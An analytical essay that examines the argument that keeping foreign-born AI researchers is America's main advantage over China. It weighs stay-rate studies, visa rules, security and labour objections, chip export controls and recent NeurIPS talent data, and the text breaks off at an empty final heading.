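# Keeping foreign-born AI researchers as America's main advantage over China

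## The argument that retention is America's main advantage

Since 2019, several Washington research groups and a congressional commission have argued that the United States has an advantage over China in artificial intelligence (AI) because gifted people from around the world, including China, want to study and work there, and most who come stay. They argue that money alone cannot buy this advantage. In its strongest form, the argument is that this is the country's most powerful lasting advantage, because China will train far more scientists of its own.

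The argument grew out of counts of who does AI research. In April 2019 Joy Dantong Ma of the Paulson Institute, a think tank on US-China relations, looked up who had written the papers accepted the year before by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She found that more than half of the top AI researchers in the United States had come from other countries. Axios brought the result to a wider public in *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019).

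Four documents then made the case at length. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, by Remco Zwetsloot, James Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang, in December 2019. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, published *The American AI Century* the same month. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body of 15 technologists, executives and security specialists, took up the argument in its *Final Report* in March 2021. Zwetsloot's *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, published that October by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), stated it most strongly. The four are not fully independent, because Zwetsloot worked on two of them and Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, wrote the foreword to the CNAS report.

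All four discuss "attracting and retaining" talent together, but retention means keeping researchers who already study or work in the United States, while attraction means drawing new ones from abroad. The hard data from 2019 concern retention, and the evidence on attraction comes mostly from opinion surveys.

### From student visa to green card

A hypothetical student born in India begins a doctorate in machine learning at an American university. The rules and figures below are those of 2019 to 2021, when the argument took shape.

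Foreign students arrive on an F-1 visa, which has no annual cap. After graduation, Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets them work for an American employer on the same visa for up to three years if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and up to one year otherwise. OPT has no cap either, and most foreign AI graduates use it. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot found in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020) that 84% of the non-citizens in their survey who worked in the United States had been on OPT at some point. OPT is legally vulnerable because it rests on a regulation rather than a statute, so an administration can try to withdraw it without a vote in Congress. According to Zwetsloot, the first Trump administration reportedly came close to doing so.

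She first faces a cap when she needs to stay longer than OPT allows. The usual choice is the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled employees, for which her employer must apply. Most private employers compete for 85,000 of these a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced degrees from US universities, and a lottery decides who gets one. CNAS counted 199,000 applications in 2018. The denial rate for new applicants rose from 6% in fiscal year 2015 to 32% in fiscal year 2019. OPT gives her time to enter the lottery more than once. If she keeps losing, she can try for an O-1, an uncapped visa for people of "extraordinary ability". She must meet three of eight criteria, such as major prizes or publications, and immigration lawyers often advise against applying because the outcome is uncertain.

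The longest wait is for the green card, which grants permanent residence and, some years later, the chance of citizenship. US law allows 140,000 employment-based green cards a year. Workers' spouses and children count towards that total, so fewer than half go to the workers themselves, as NSCAI staff pointed out in *The Talent Competition* (2021). There is also a cap for each country of birth, which hurts Indian applicants more than the overall limit does. In 2020 the backlog of approved applicants passed 1.2 million people. The CSET study cited an estimated wait of about 50 years for an Indian AI PhD whose employer sponsored her in 2019. Two years later Zwetsloot put the projected wait for an Indian STEM PhD at 84 years. These figures come from dividing the queue by the annual quota, and any change in the law would alter them, but for now an Indian PhD cannot count on getting a green card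 during her working life.

While she waits, she depends on her sponsor. If she leaves because she is underpaid, she risks losing her place, and if she wants to found a company, no visa exists for that purpose. CSET found some evidence of this in where graduates work. Among those who entered the private sector, more than 40% of the Americans joined small companies, compared with fewer than 20% of the international graduates.

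### The five premises

The case for retention rests on five claims:

1. Skilled people drive progress in AI.
2. The United States depends on foreign-born people for much of its skill.
3. Most of those who train in the United States stay there.
4. China cannot easily copy this.
5. US immigration policy can strengthen the advantage or waste it.

Zwetsloot relied on a review of innovation research in which two economists judged that increasing the supply of human capital is the best tool governments have for lasting technological progress. CNAS argued that training a new generation of American-born scientists takes decades, while an employer can hire an immigrant who already has the skills. But even a good researcher contributes little without a laboratory, colleagues or computers. The Quincy Institute, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, argued in a 2026 brief that skills become an advantage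 only inside institutions that can turn them into knowledge and products.

America's AI sector depends on foreigners. In 2019 two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes were international, according to CSET, and the number of American students in those programmes had not grown since 1990. More than half of the AI workforce was born abroad. The international share of students has remained high. NFAP's *U.S. Immigration Policy and the Competition with China* (2023) puts it at 71% for full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences.

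The universities are also the main route into the US labour market for foreign-born AI workers. About 70% of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for permanent residence had studied in the United States, as had more than half of the international AI workers who entered the labour market each year. Graduates are therefore central to the argument. If they leave, the country loses people it has already trained, and employers have to look abroad for replacements.

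### How many stay

For their 2019 study, Zwetsloot and his co-authors at CSET collected career data on 2,000 people who had recently finished AI doctorates at US universities, 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals, and the results of several surveys. Their main measure was the stay rate, the share of foreign graduates still in the country after a given number of years.

About 90% of the international graduates took a job in the United States after their degree, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Stay rates exceeded 90% for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and were around 75% for Europeans. The Chinese rate was 91%, a figure CSET later quoted to support its view of Chinese talent in American AI. Most of those who left went to American allies and partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. Under 20% of those who left went to China,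 so fewer than one in 25 of all the international graduates moved there within five years.

That result went against the common belief at the time that American universities were training China's AI workforce. The authors also found no recent fall in retention in any of their sources, despite reports that more foreign graduates had begun to leave.

These figures, however, describe people who chose a career in the 2010s, under the visa rules and job markets of those years, and the AI-specific data stop five years after graduation. The authors expected stay rates to remain high after that, and the wider STEM data support them. Zwetsloot reported that 88% of Chinese STEM PhDs who graduated in 2008 and 2009 were still in the United States ten years later. But those graduates were comparing America with a much poorer China, so their choices are weak evidence of what a graduate of 2019 would do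 by 2029.

The data also leave out most graduates. US universities were awarding international students about 3,000 AI-related doctorates and 44,000 master's degrees a year, but no government survey followed the master's graduates into their careers. A high stay rate for PhDs therefore covers only a small part of the group. PhDs are the right people to count if the concern is leading research, but the main evidence on the supply of engineers for AI companies is missing.

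Aiken and colleagues surveyed 254 people who had earned doctorates at top-ranking US programmes within the previous ten years, 43 of whom now worked abroad, about why they had stayed in the US or left. Those who had stayed mentioned location, research interests and interesting technical problems, while those who had left mostly talked about family and work. In their own words, half of the leavers named family as a reason and 23% named immigration. On a list of set reasons, 33% marked the US immigration system as extremely relevant and another 26% as somewhat relevant.

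Zwetsloot later cited this survey as showing that around 60% of those who left considered immigration issues relevant to their decision. The number is correct, but it combines the survey's two degrees of relevance and is based on 43 people. It is fairer to say that visas were a main cause of departure for a minority and one consideration among several for others. The stronger finding is that 60% of the non-citizens still working in the United States reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, and more than three-quarters of that group said the difficulties made them more likely to leave.

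### Why China cannot easily copy it

An asymmetric advantage is a strength that a rival cannot easily copy, even with heavy spending. Zwetsloot reached the idea by way of arithmetic. The Soviet Union had roughly as many people as the United States, and Washington could compete with it by training more Americans. China has four times the American population and has spent heavily on its universities, with the following results:

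| STEM degrees awarded | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's, 2019 | 1,886,000 | 445,000 |
| Master's, 2019 | 326,000 | 171,000 |
| PhD, 2019 | 50,000 | 34,000 |
| PhD, 2025 (projected in 2021) | 77,000 | 40,000 |

Only about 23,000 of the 40,000 American doctorates projected for 2025 would go to domestic students. The objection that Chinese degrees are worth less no longer held for doctorates, since Chinese universities in the world's top 500 awarded an estimated 26,500 STEM PhDs in 2019, compared with 22,000 from American universities of similar rank. Zwetsloot partly accepted the objection for bachelor's and master's degrees, because most Chinese graduates at those levels came from weaker institutions.

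If the United States can't match China with domestic talent alone, it has to recruit from abroad. Zwetsloot therefore called the ability to attract and retain international talent the "most powerful—and perhaps only—lasting and asymmetric American advantage".

Zwetsloot's evidence that China cannot do the same comes from two surveys that asked scientists and engineers where they would consider moving. *Nature* ran one across the sciences in 2012, and the other covered leading AI researchers in 2019. In both, nearly 60% would consider the United States and about 10% would consider China. People who would consider moving may not move, and Zwetsloot called the data imperfect. Still, a gap of that size in two different groups, seven years apart, is hard to attribute to chance.

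His explanation is political. Many respondents to the *Nature* survey expected China to produce more future breakthroughs than America but were still unwilling to live there. Foreign scientists who did accept posts under Chinese talent programmes often left within a few years, complaining of favouritism in funding, censorship of tools such as Google Scholar, the language barrier and pollution. CSET's *The US-China Tech Wars* also attributes the poor results of the Thousand Talents programme, China's best-known recruitment scheme, largely to tightening political control. Money cannot remove these obstacles, and the Communist Party does not want to remove them. Neufeld (2024) later built an essay on US-China competition around the same "asymmetric advantage".

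This reasoning has a gap. Because so many of America's foreign researchers are Chinese, China could weaken the American position without attracting Germans or Indians, if more of its own graduates stayed home or went back. Censorship and the Chinese language may deter outsiders far more than people who grew up with both. Surveys of foreigners are of little use here, so Zwetsloot had to rely on the stay rates of Chinese PhDs and on a study of conference attendees, which suggested that the United States might host more than twice as many top Chinese AI researchers as China did. Those figures favored the United States in 2021, but researchers can change their minds, and data from 2022 onward are needed to show whether they have.

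### What policy can add or waste

The case for urgency is that Congress has left the main immigration caps almost unchanged since 1990, while other countries have made it easier for the same people to immigrate. Canada put up billboards in American technology hubs inviting workers with H-1B problems to move north, and Zwetsloot estimated that American companies and universities lost more than 20,000 workers to Canada between 2017 and 2019. The share of US universities that blamed visa problems for falling international enrolment rose from 34% in 2016 to 87% in 2019.

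Zwetsloot and his co-authors also feared that losses would be hard to reverse. Researchers go where other researchers are, so a country that gets ahead for a few years can keep the lead. In a passage quoted in Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), they warned that even a short-term rise in other countries' appeal could have "potentially irreversible consequences".

The study's own results seem at odds with this warning, because it reported that visa obstacles had grown for two decades but found no decline in retention. One could conclude that visas matter less than jobs, and that people will put up with a bad system to work at the best laboratories. CSET's answer was that the immigration system had done little harm while the United States had no serious competitor in technology, and that this period was ending. America's share of funding deals for AI start-ups, for example, had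 fallen from over 70% in 2013 to 40% in 2018. This answer is plausible, but it was a forecast that the data of 2019 could not confirm.

### How high each body ranked talent

These bodies took different positions, and stated them more carefully than short versions of the argument do, which often imply that all of them placed foreign talent above chips, data and money.

CSET called retaining foreign students and maintaining a steady inflow of new ones "among the most important things" the country could do to stay ahead in AI. CNAS described international talent as a "cornerstone of American innovation" and saw a "natural advantage" in the number of people who wanted to come. But human talent was only one of seven areas in its plan, which also covered research funding, hardware and the theft of technology, and it also called American companies "a key comparative advantage". CNAS's *America Desperately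 Needs AI Talent, Immigrants Included* (2019), written by one of the report's authors and published a few days later, went further and called talent, both American and immigrant, the country's "most important resource".

Zwetsloot's CSIS paper ranks immigration higher than the other three do, but its evidence does not fully support that ranking. He compared graduates, survey answers and stay rates, but "perhaps only" would also require comparing immigration with America's lead in chips and private capital, which he did not do. The heading of that part of the paper makes a narrower claim, that immigration is the "key asymmetric talent advantage", meaning the main one within the competition for people.

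In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, NSCAI described AI as a stack of six elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. It ranked talent as "the most essential requirement" because people create and manage the other five, but this included talent of every origin. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work also called the lack of people the "single greatest inhibitor" to adopting AI, but they were writing about the government's shortage of technical staff for national security work. For the workforce as a whole, NSCAI wanted Congress both to pass a large education bill and to make immigration easier.

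CSET's *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness* reproduces a passage in which the commission wrote that America's advantage in immigration is harder for other countries to copy than financial resources or hardware capacity. This ranks advantages by how long they are likely to last, and a country with an advantage that nobody can copy can still lose because it lacks chips. The figures beside the claim are only indirect evidence of an advantage over China, because they count inventors in 2013 and compare the United States with Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not China.

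NSCAI also saw immigration as a way to slow China down. It wanted the United States to hold a "decisive majority" of the world's AI talent, and it thought drawing people away from competing countries was "just as important" as bringing them in. More Chinese researchers in America would force Beijing either to keep losing them or to stop its citizens from studying and working abroad. The commission did not treat talent as a substitute for hardware, and in the same report's chapter on microelectronics it urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

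## Objections from security, labour and computing power

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence hoped to attract China's researchers to America, but critics in Congress fear that these researchers carry American knowledge to the Chinese military. Other critics object that skilled immigrants cost Americans jobs and pay, that chips matter more than people, or that AI will soon do much of the research itself.

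### Security

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sets out the security objection at length. The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025) attributes the report to the committee's Republicans. The committee looked for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners. It found about 1,400, more than 700 of which involved institutions tied to China's defence industry. One of them, on a mathematical method for making decisions under uncertainty, had authors in Texas, in Arizona and at Beihang University, which works closely with the Chinese military and has been on a US export blacklist since 2001. The US Navy funded the work under a grant on planning missions for swarms of autonomous machines.

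Some Pentagon officials reply that this is "fundamental research", which anyone can read once it is published. A second report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA*, answers that partners gain more than the published paper, because they also see raw data, work in the laboratory and learn early which ideas are promising. Its best-known example is from 2006, when a Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, encouraged a collaboration with a laboratory in China, and the faculty approved it. Liu then allegedly passed proprietary research to China, where state media reported in 2018 that mass production of such materials had begun.

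AI companies run a similar risk with their own staff. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

This objection applies even when stay rates are high. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites Chinese government directives that encourage scholars who remain abroad to take part-time posts in China, do research for Chinese institutions and file Chinese patents on discoveries made in foreign laboratories. Someone who does this still transfers technology to China, even though the talent studies count them as retained. But the 1,400 papers are joint work with institutions in China. They give the Pentagon good reason to stop funding such work, but are weak evidence of how often Chinese-born researchers living in America pass on secrets.

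The committee's remedy goes much further than its evidence. It would deny visas to applicants affiliated with any of 58 universities that China's defence-technology agency helps to run. These are fewer than 2% of Chinese universities, but they include Tsinghua and Peking, the two most prestigious. *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* (Burke, 2021) had already pointed out that few if any major Chinese universities lack military ties, because Beijing wants all its leading universities to share research with the military. It also noted that a broad ban could exclude a doctoral student because of where she took her bachelor's degree.

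Supporters of retention want narrower safeguards. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, calls the fear of theft legitimate but wants better security measures that do not alienate Chinese researchers. In the Quincy Institute brief *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) proposes leaving most university research open, screening individual projects in defined areas such as advanced chipmaking and military AI, and giving universities money for the staff to do the screening. Some of the Pentagon's first steps after the committee's report were similarly narrow. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* lists among them a ban on research grants to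 listed Chinese military companies and a shared store of risk reviews.

Simon also points to the China Initiative, under which the Justice Department pursued suspected Chinese espionage from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges of economic espionage or intellectual property theft. About 88% of the defendants were of Chinese ancestry. By 2021, roughly a third of the cases had produced convictions, and many of the cases about undisclosed ties and similar breaches of research rules had ended in dismissal or acquittal. This is strong evidence that prosecutors chose their targets badly, but weaker evidence of how common theft is, because undetected thefts don't reach court.

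The one attempt to put a price on the risk has the same weakness. *Exceptional by Design* (Ozimek, O'Brien and Lettieri, 2025), a report for the Economic Innovation Group, cites a 2021 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The study used average salaries to estimate what Chinese scientists, engineers and students contribute to the US economy. It compared this with the cost of stolen intellectual property, taken from court cases, plus an estimate for the know-how people take with them when they leave. The contribution was far larger than the cost, even with high estimates of the losses. However, the committee most fears the loss of a military lead, which has no market price.

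Settling the matter would require knowing how many harmful transfers happen through joint projects, returning students and employees, and how many of those transfers project screening would have stopped. These sources give no such count, but the committee's own examples favour the narrower approach. Most are collaborations that the Pentagon could have refused to fund, and at Duke the faculty had a chance to say no.

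### Jobs and wages

Ron Hira, a public policy professor, argues that the H-1B programme is harming American workers "badly, and on a large scale". The usual academic support is a 2003 paper by George Borjas, a Harvard economist, who estimated that when immigration raises the supply of a type of worker by 10%, the wages of competing workers fall by 3 to 4%. The House Select Committee on the CCP makes a similar complaint about universities. One of the six it examined used federal grants or contracts to pay 402 Chinese graduate staff, and the committee regards each post as a possible opportunity lost to an American.

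Many H-1B workers also do jobs that are far from frontier research. Ozimek and colleagues, who want to triple the size of the programme, concede that the lottery, as of January 2025, took no account of skill. A chief technical officer offered $500,000 had the same chance of selection as an entry-level data analyst. The average H-1B worker earned $130,000 in 2023, twice the average for all US workers but well below what a company would pay a leading AI scientist. The objection is therefore sound against defending the whole H-1B programme as a way of keeping elite researchers, but not against the narrower case for keeping the researchers themselves.

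Ozimek and colleagues reply that Borjas measured only how one group's wages changed relative to another's. If a country admitted only doctors, they argue, doctors' pay would grow more slowly and everyone else's faster, since the newcomers also buy cars and haircuts, but the comparison could not show whether doctors ended up poorer than before. Borjas wrote that he had left out the possibility that skilled immigrants speed up technological change. Even on this account, an American machine-learning engineer is right to expect more competition, and whether she gains overall depends on whether immigrants make the whole economy more inventive.

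Evidence on that point from recent decades is mixed. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) notes that comparisons between US states suggest that educated immigrants increase patenting by natives, while comparisons between cities find no significant effect. Such studies are hard to interpret because immigrants tend to move to places that are already inventive. Two historical episodes largely avoid this problem, because political upheaval abroad determined when the scientists left and had shaped what they worked on.

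### Soviet mathematicians and German chemists

For most of the Soviet period, the authorities kept the country's mathematicians away from Western colleagues, and the two groups specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and the 336 who went to the United States were exceptionally productive. Their arrival gave Americans in fields such as integral equations strong new colleagues and rivals, but had little effect on those in fields such as statistics.

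Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), used this difference as a natural experiment, an event that affects some people and not others, much as a planned trial would. They scored about 29,000 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier publications matched the Soviet mix of fields. They then estimated how the change in output after 1992 varied with that score, allowing for each person's usual output and career stage and for the general trend in each year.

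Moser and colleagues studied chemists whom the Nazi government dismissed from German and Austrian universities from 1933, most of them because they were Jewish. They compared types of invention in which those who emigrated to America had patents with types in which only other German chemists had them.

| | Borjas and Doran | Moser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals in the US | 336 Soviet mathematicians | 26 academic chemists |
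| Comparison | Americans with high and low overlap with Soviet fields | 60 patent classes with émigré patents, 106 without |
| Outcome measured | Papers and citations, 1978–2008 | US inventors' patents, 1920–1970 |
| Main result | About a third fewer papers at full overlap | 31% more patents in émigré fields |
| Total output | No clear growth | Growth, mainly from new inventors |

The loss of a third describes an extreme case that applied to few people. Borjas and Doran found that moving from no overlap to a perfect match reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over the 17 years to 2008. The average American published 6.8 papers in that period. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the closest match was about 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the typical loss was smaller.

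The paper attributes the Americans' losses to a shortage of posts. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates at the leading mathematics departments fell slightly in the early 1990s, from 3,740 to 3,613, as the Soviet émigrés arrived. Some Americans moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, so the country gained excellent mathematicians but published few additional papers. But keeping the Soviets out would not have prevented all of the losses. In a comparison of 26 countries, mathematicians lost more where more émigrés settled, but also where local mathematicians relied more on international journals, in which Soviets could now compete from home.

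The émigré chemists enlarged their field by attracting other inventors to their specialities, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Established American inventors did not become more productive. The 31% estimate could be wrong if the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To check, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not those chemists later reached the United States, and found a larger increase of 71%. The estimate shrank most when they allowed for existing trends in each class, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

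The two results are compatible. Neither group of established researchers became more productive, and the results differed because only one field had room to grow. In AI, university posts are limited, as they were in mathematics, but companies can open new laboratories, as chemical firms could. The case for keeping foreign-born researchers is therefore stronger for industry than for universities, unless computing power is so scarce that each new researcher takes chips from another.

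The effect on American workers depends on whether AI employers create more research jobs when more researchers are available. The H-1B lottery offers a partial test, since chance decides which firms get their workers. Ozimek and colleagues cite a study in which start-ups that won were more likely than losers to attract venture capital, to go public or be bought, and to obtain patents. The study does not show what happened to Americans who might have taken the jobs. ITIF calls fears of displacement unfounded and cites a forecast that half of AI-related jobs could be unfilled by 2027. That is a weak reply, because a forecast of vacancies does not show what employers would do if they had to pay more. Ozimek and colleagues themselves consider "shortages" a poor basis for immigration policy.

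### Chips and computing power

Restricting China's access to advanced chips may do more to protect America's advantage than keeping foreign-born researchers, even if the earlier points about talent are right. Large AI models need many of these chips, so a limit on them slows every Chinese laboratory, however good its staff. Chinese companies had got around earlier limits by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

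Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That is one company's forecast of the worst case, and the licensing system may leave some access open. But it is a large effect for a single rule, and it would come much sooner than the results of any change to green cards.

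Supporters of retention can answer that America's lead in chips also depends on foreign-born people. Immigrants account for more than a third of US patents in semiconductor and telecommunications equipment, according to Ozimek and colleagues. Companies in these industries often need a "deemed export" licence before a foreign employee may work with controlled technology. Burke found that nearly half of the licences approved between 2015 and 2019 were for Chinese nationals, and that the wait had since grown from a few weeks to between six and eight months. Simon adds that China still struggles with the most advanced chips partly because the work relies on skills that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. Driving away engineers who have those skills would also weaken America's lead in chips.

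Comparing chip restrictions and immigration properly would require a common measure, such as how many months each changes the gap between American and Chinese models. Moonshot's forecast is a rough starting point for chips, but Zwetsloot offered nothing similar for immigration. For the next few years, restricting chips looks like the stronger way to slow China, which counts against calling talent America's most powerful advantage. NSCAI's narrower claim that an advantage in immigration is harder to copy than one in hardware still stands.

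### AI that does research

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a country may need fewer of them, and a long campaign to reform immigration could succeed only after the need has passed. The best recent evidence, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is mixed.

In October 2026 Google reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the long-term trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits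 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The 88% figure shows that people are still needed, but not how many. If one engineer can now steer ten times as many changes, a laboratory could keep the same percentage with a much smaller staff, which would make foreign researchers less important, or keep its staff and attempt far more, which would make each of them more valuable. Steering requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, so automation could make senior scientists scarcer while removing the junior jobs in which foreign graduates begin their American careers. Hiring figures would be a better guide than code counts, especially if they showed whether laboratories with more computing power still compete for additional researchers.

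For now, the October report supports the view that people are still needed. It also strengthens the case for chips, because the company credited computing power for its best result.

### A race for people or between systems

Simon defends openness to foreign talent but objects to the way many other supporters describe the competition with China. ITIF calls it "largely zero-sum", because for every Chinese-born AI researcher the United States attracts, China has one fewer. NSCAI reasoned similarly when it proposed drawing talent away from rivals. Simon thinks the real competition is between two national systems for training people and using their skills, and that China's gains from American universities matter less than whether the United States gains more.

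He still holds four of the five premises behind the case for retention, but is now less confident of the fifth, that China cannot easily copy the advantage. He still sees obstacles in China, such as bureaucratic control of research and weak links between universities and industry. But he warns that American restrictions push the Chinese government to overcome them, and notes that China now has a visa for young foreign talent and plans for recruitment centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

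The change affects how one judges a researcher who goes home. In a zero-sum race, she is a loss to America and a gain to China. On Simon's account, she has already spent years producing papers and patents in American laboratories, and her later contacts help Americans learn about Chinese science. The House Select Committee on the CCP disputes that last benefit, pointing out that China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic publications. Simon's view fits published research, which both countries can use, much better than it fits trade secrets and chipmaking skills, whose value depends on the other side not having them.

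ITIF's calculation also depends on where researchers go when they leave the United States. In CSET's 2019 study, the graduates who left mostly went to allied countries, so China did not gain the researchers America lost. But Simon himself cites Stanford research on China-born scientists in all fields, which found that departures rose by about 75% after 2018 and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

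## Whether foreign-born researchers still come and stay

Stanford's figures on departures cover all fields. For AI alone, the best evidence comes from two studies by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Both build on the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's MacroPolo research group ran until it closed in 2025. The tracker records where researchers with papers at NeurIPS got their first degree, went to graduate school and now work. It uses the country of the first degree as a proxy for nationality, so a Chinese-origin researcher is someone with an undergraduate degree from China.

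### Those already in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits the tracker's first sample, 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Exactly 100 of them were Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or were postdocs.

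The 87% figure is close to CSET's 91% for Chinese AI PhDs, but CSET followed people from the end of their degree, when moving is easiest. The 2019 sample includes anyone then at a US institution, and some of them had probably settled years before. New graduates could therefore be leaving at a higher rate than the sample as a whole. The sample is also small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 79% to 92% by chance alone.

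On the other hand, the six years were a hard test, with threats of a ban on Chinese students, the China Initiative prosecutions and pandemic border closures, all while Chinese laboratories were catching up with American ones. Sheehan told the business news site KrASIA that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had kept these researchers.

The Stanford finding of a 75% rise in departures does not contradict him. If 13 out of 100 people leave over six years, about 2.3% leave each year. If the earlier rate had been 1.3%, that would be a rise of about 75%, and the great majority would still have stayed.

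### What a few returnees are worth

The ten who went to China were unusually successful. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which has since raised more than a billion dollars. Many American start-ups now build on its openly released Kimi models.

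A stay rate counts Yang the same as a researcher who left for a quiet teaching post. If a few people make most of the progress in AI, a country could keep 87% of its researchers and still lose much of what the whole group would have achieved. Two of the ten returnees founded companies, compared with three of the 87 who stayed. That fits this worry, although the numbers are tiny.

But returning to China may itself explain some of the returnees' success, because China offered them money and senior positions while its AI industry was growing fast. China might also have produced a company like Moonshot without Yang, since DeepSeek reached the frontier with a team whose members had mostly worked only in China.

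It is also hard to design policy around exceptional cases. In 2019 nobody could have known which of the hundred researchers would found Moonshot. A government can improve its odds of keeping someone like Yang by making it easier for the whole group to stay, but a few such people will leave even if the stay rate is very high.

### New arrivals

A high stay rate is weak evidence that new people are still coming. At a loss of 2.3% a year, about four-fifths of today's Chinese-origin researchers would still be in the United States in ten years even if nobody else arrived.

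Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined arrivals in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, far more than in earlier editions. China employed 41% of those traced and the United States 34%. In 2022, the United States led China 46% to 27%.

According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the data came from career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for submissions. AI tools processed the entries and people checked the results. Researchers who fill in their histories may differ from those who don't, which could shift the shares somewhat. A separate count by The Economist, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, also shows a shift toward China, with half of the researchers presenting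 at the 2025 conference having begun their careers there, up from 29% in 2019.

The 2022 baseline is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% for the United States and 28% for China in that year, so the American share has since fallen by either 12 or 8 percentage points, depending on the baseline. China leads in 2025 either way, but a sound estimate of the change needs figures for both years from the same study.

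China's share could have grown because it produced more researchers or because more of them stayed at home. Ma and Yang's figures make it possible to separate the two:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin researchers, as a share of all authors | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in China, as a share of all authors | 26% | 39% |
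| Chinese-origin researchers abroad, as a share of all authors | 20% | 18% |

The third row is the product of the first two, and the fourth is what remains. Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose by 13 points as a share of all authors. About 7 of those points came from an 11-point rise in the share of authors who were of Chinese origin, of whom an average of 63% worked in China. The other 6 came from a 12-point rise in the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers who worked in China, applied to their average share of 51.5% of all authors. So about half of China's gain would have happened even if its graduates had gone abroad as readily as before.

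The group of Chinese-origin researchers working abroad barely shrank between 2022 and 2025, but it would have grown a great deal if the share working abroad had stayed at its 2022 level of 43%. Those abroad would then have made up nearly 25% of all authors in 2025 instead of 18%, a difference of about 700 people in the sample. Not all of them would have chosen the United States, but most Chinese-origin researchers abroad do.

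Few of the missing 700 can be people who left America. Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions made up about 16% of all authors in 2019, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that only a tenth of them went to China over the next six years. Their departure would account for a shift of less than 2 percentage points. Most of the change must come from people who never left China, often because they took their doctorates there. These studies count doctoral students as working where they study, and the two institutions with the most authors in 2025 were Peking University and Tsinghua.

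Ma and Yang name two likely causes: better jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in STEM. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma calls the industry "formidable" and points to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ma and Yang's data cannot show how much each cause contributed, because a student who stays in Beijing for a good job looks the same in the data as one who stays because they couldn't get an American visa.

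These figures are all shares of the authors at a growing conference, so a smaller share can still mean more people. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of Chinese-origin researchers abroad grew if the total number of authors rose by more than about 12%, and the number working in the United States grew if the total rose by more than about 36%.

### Fewer people moving to America

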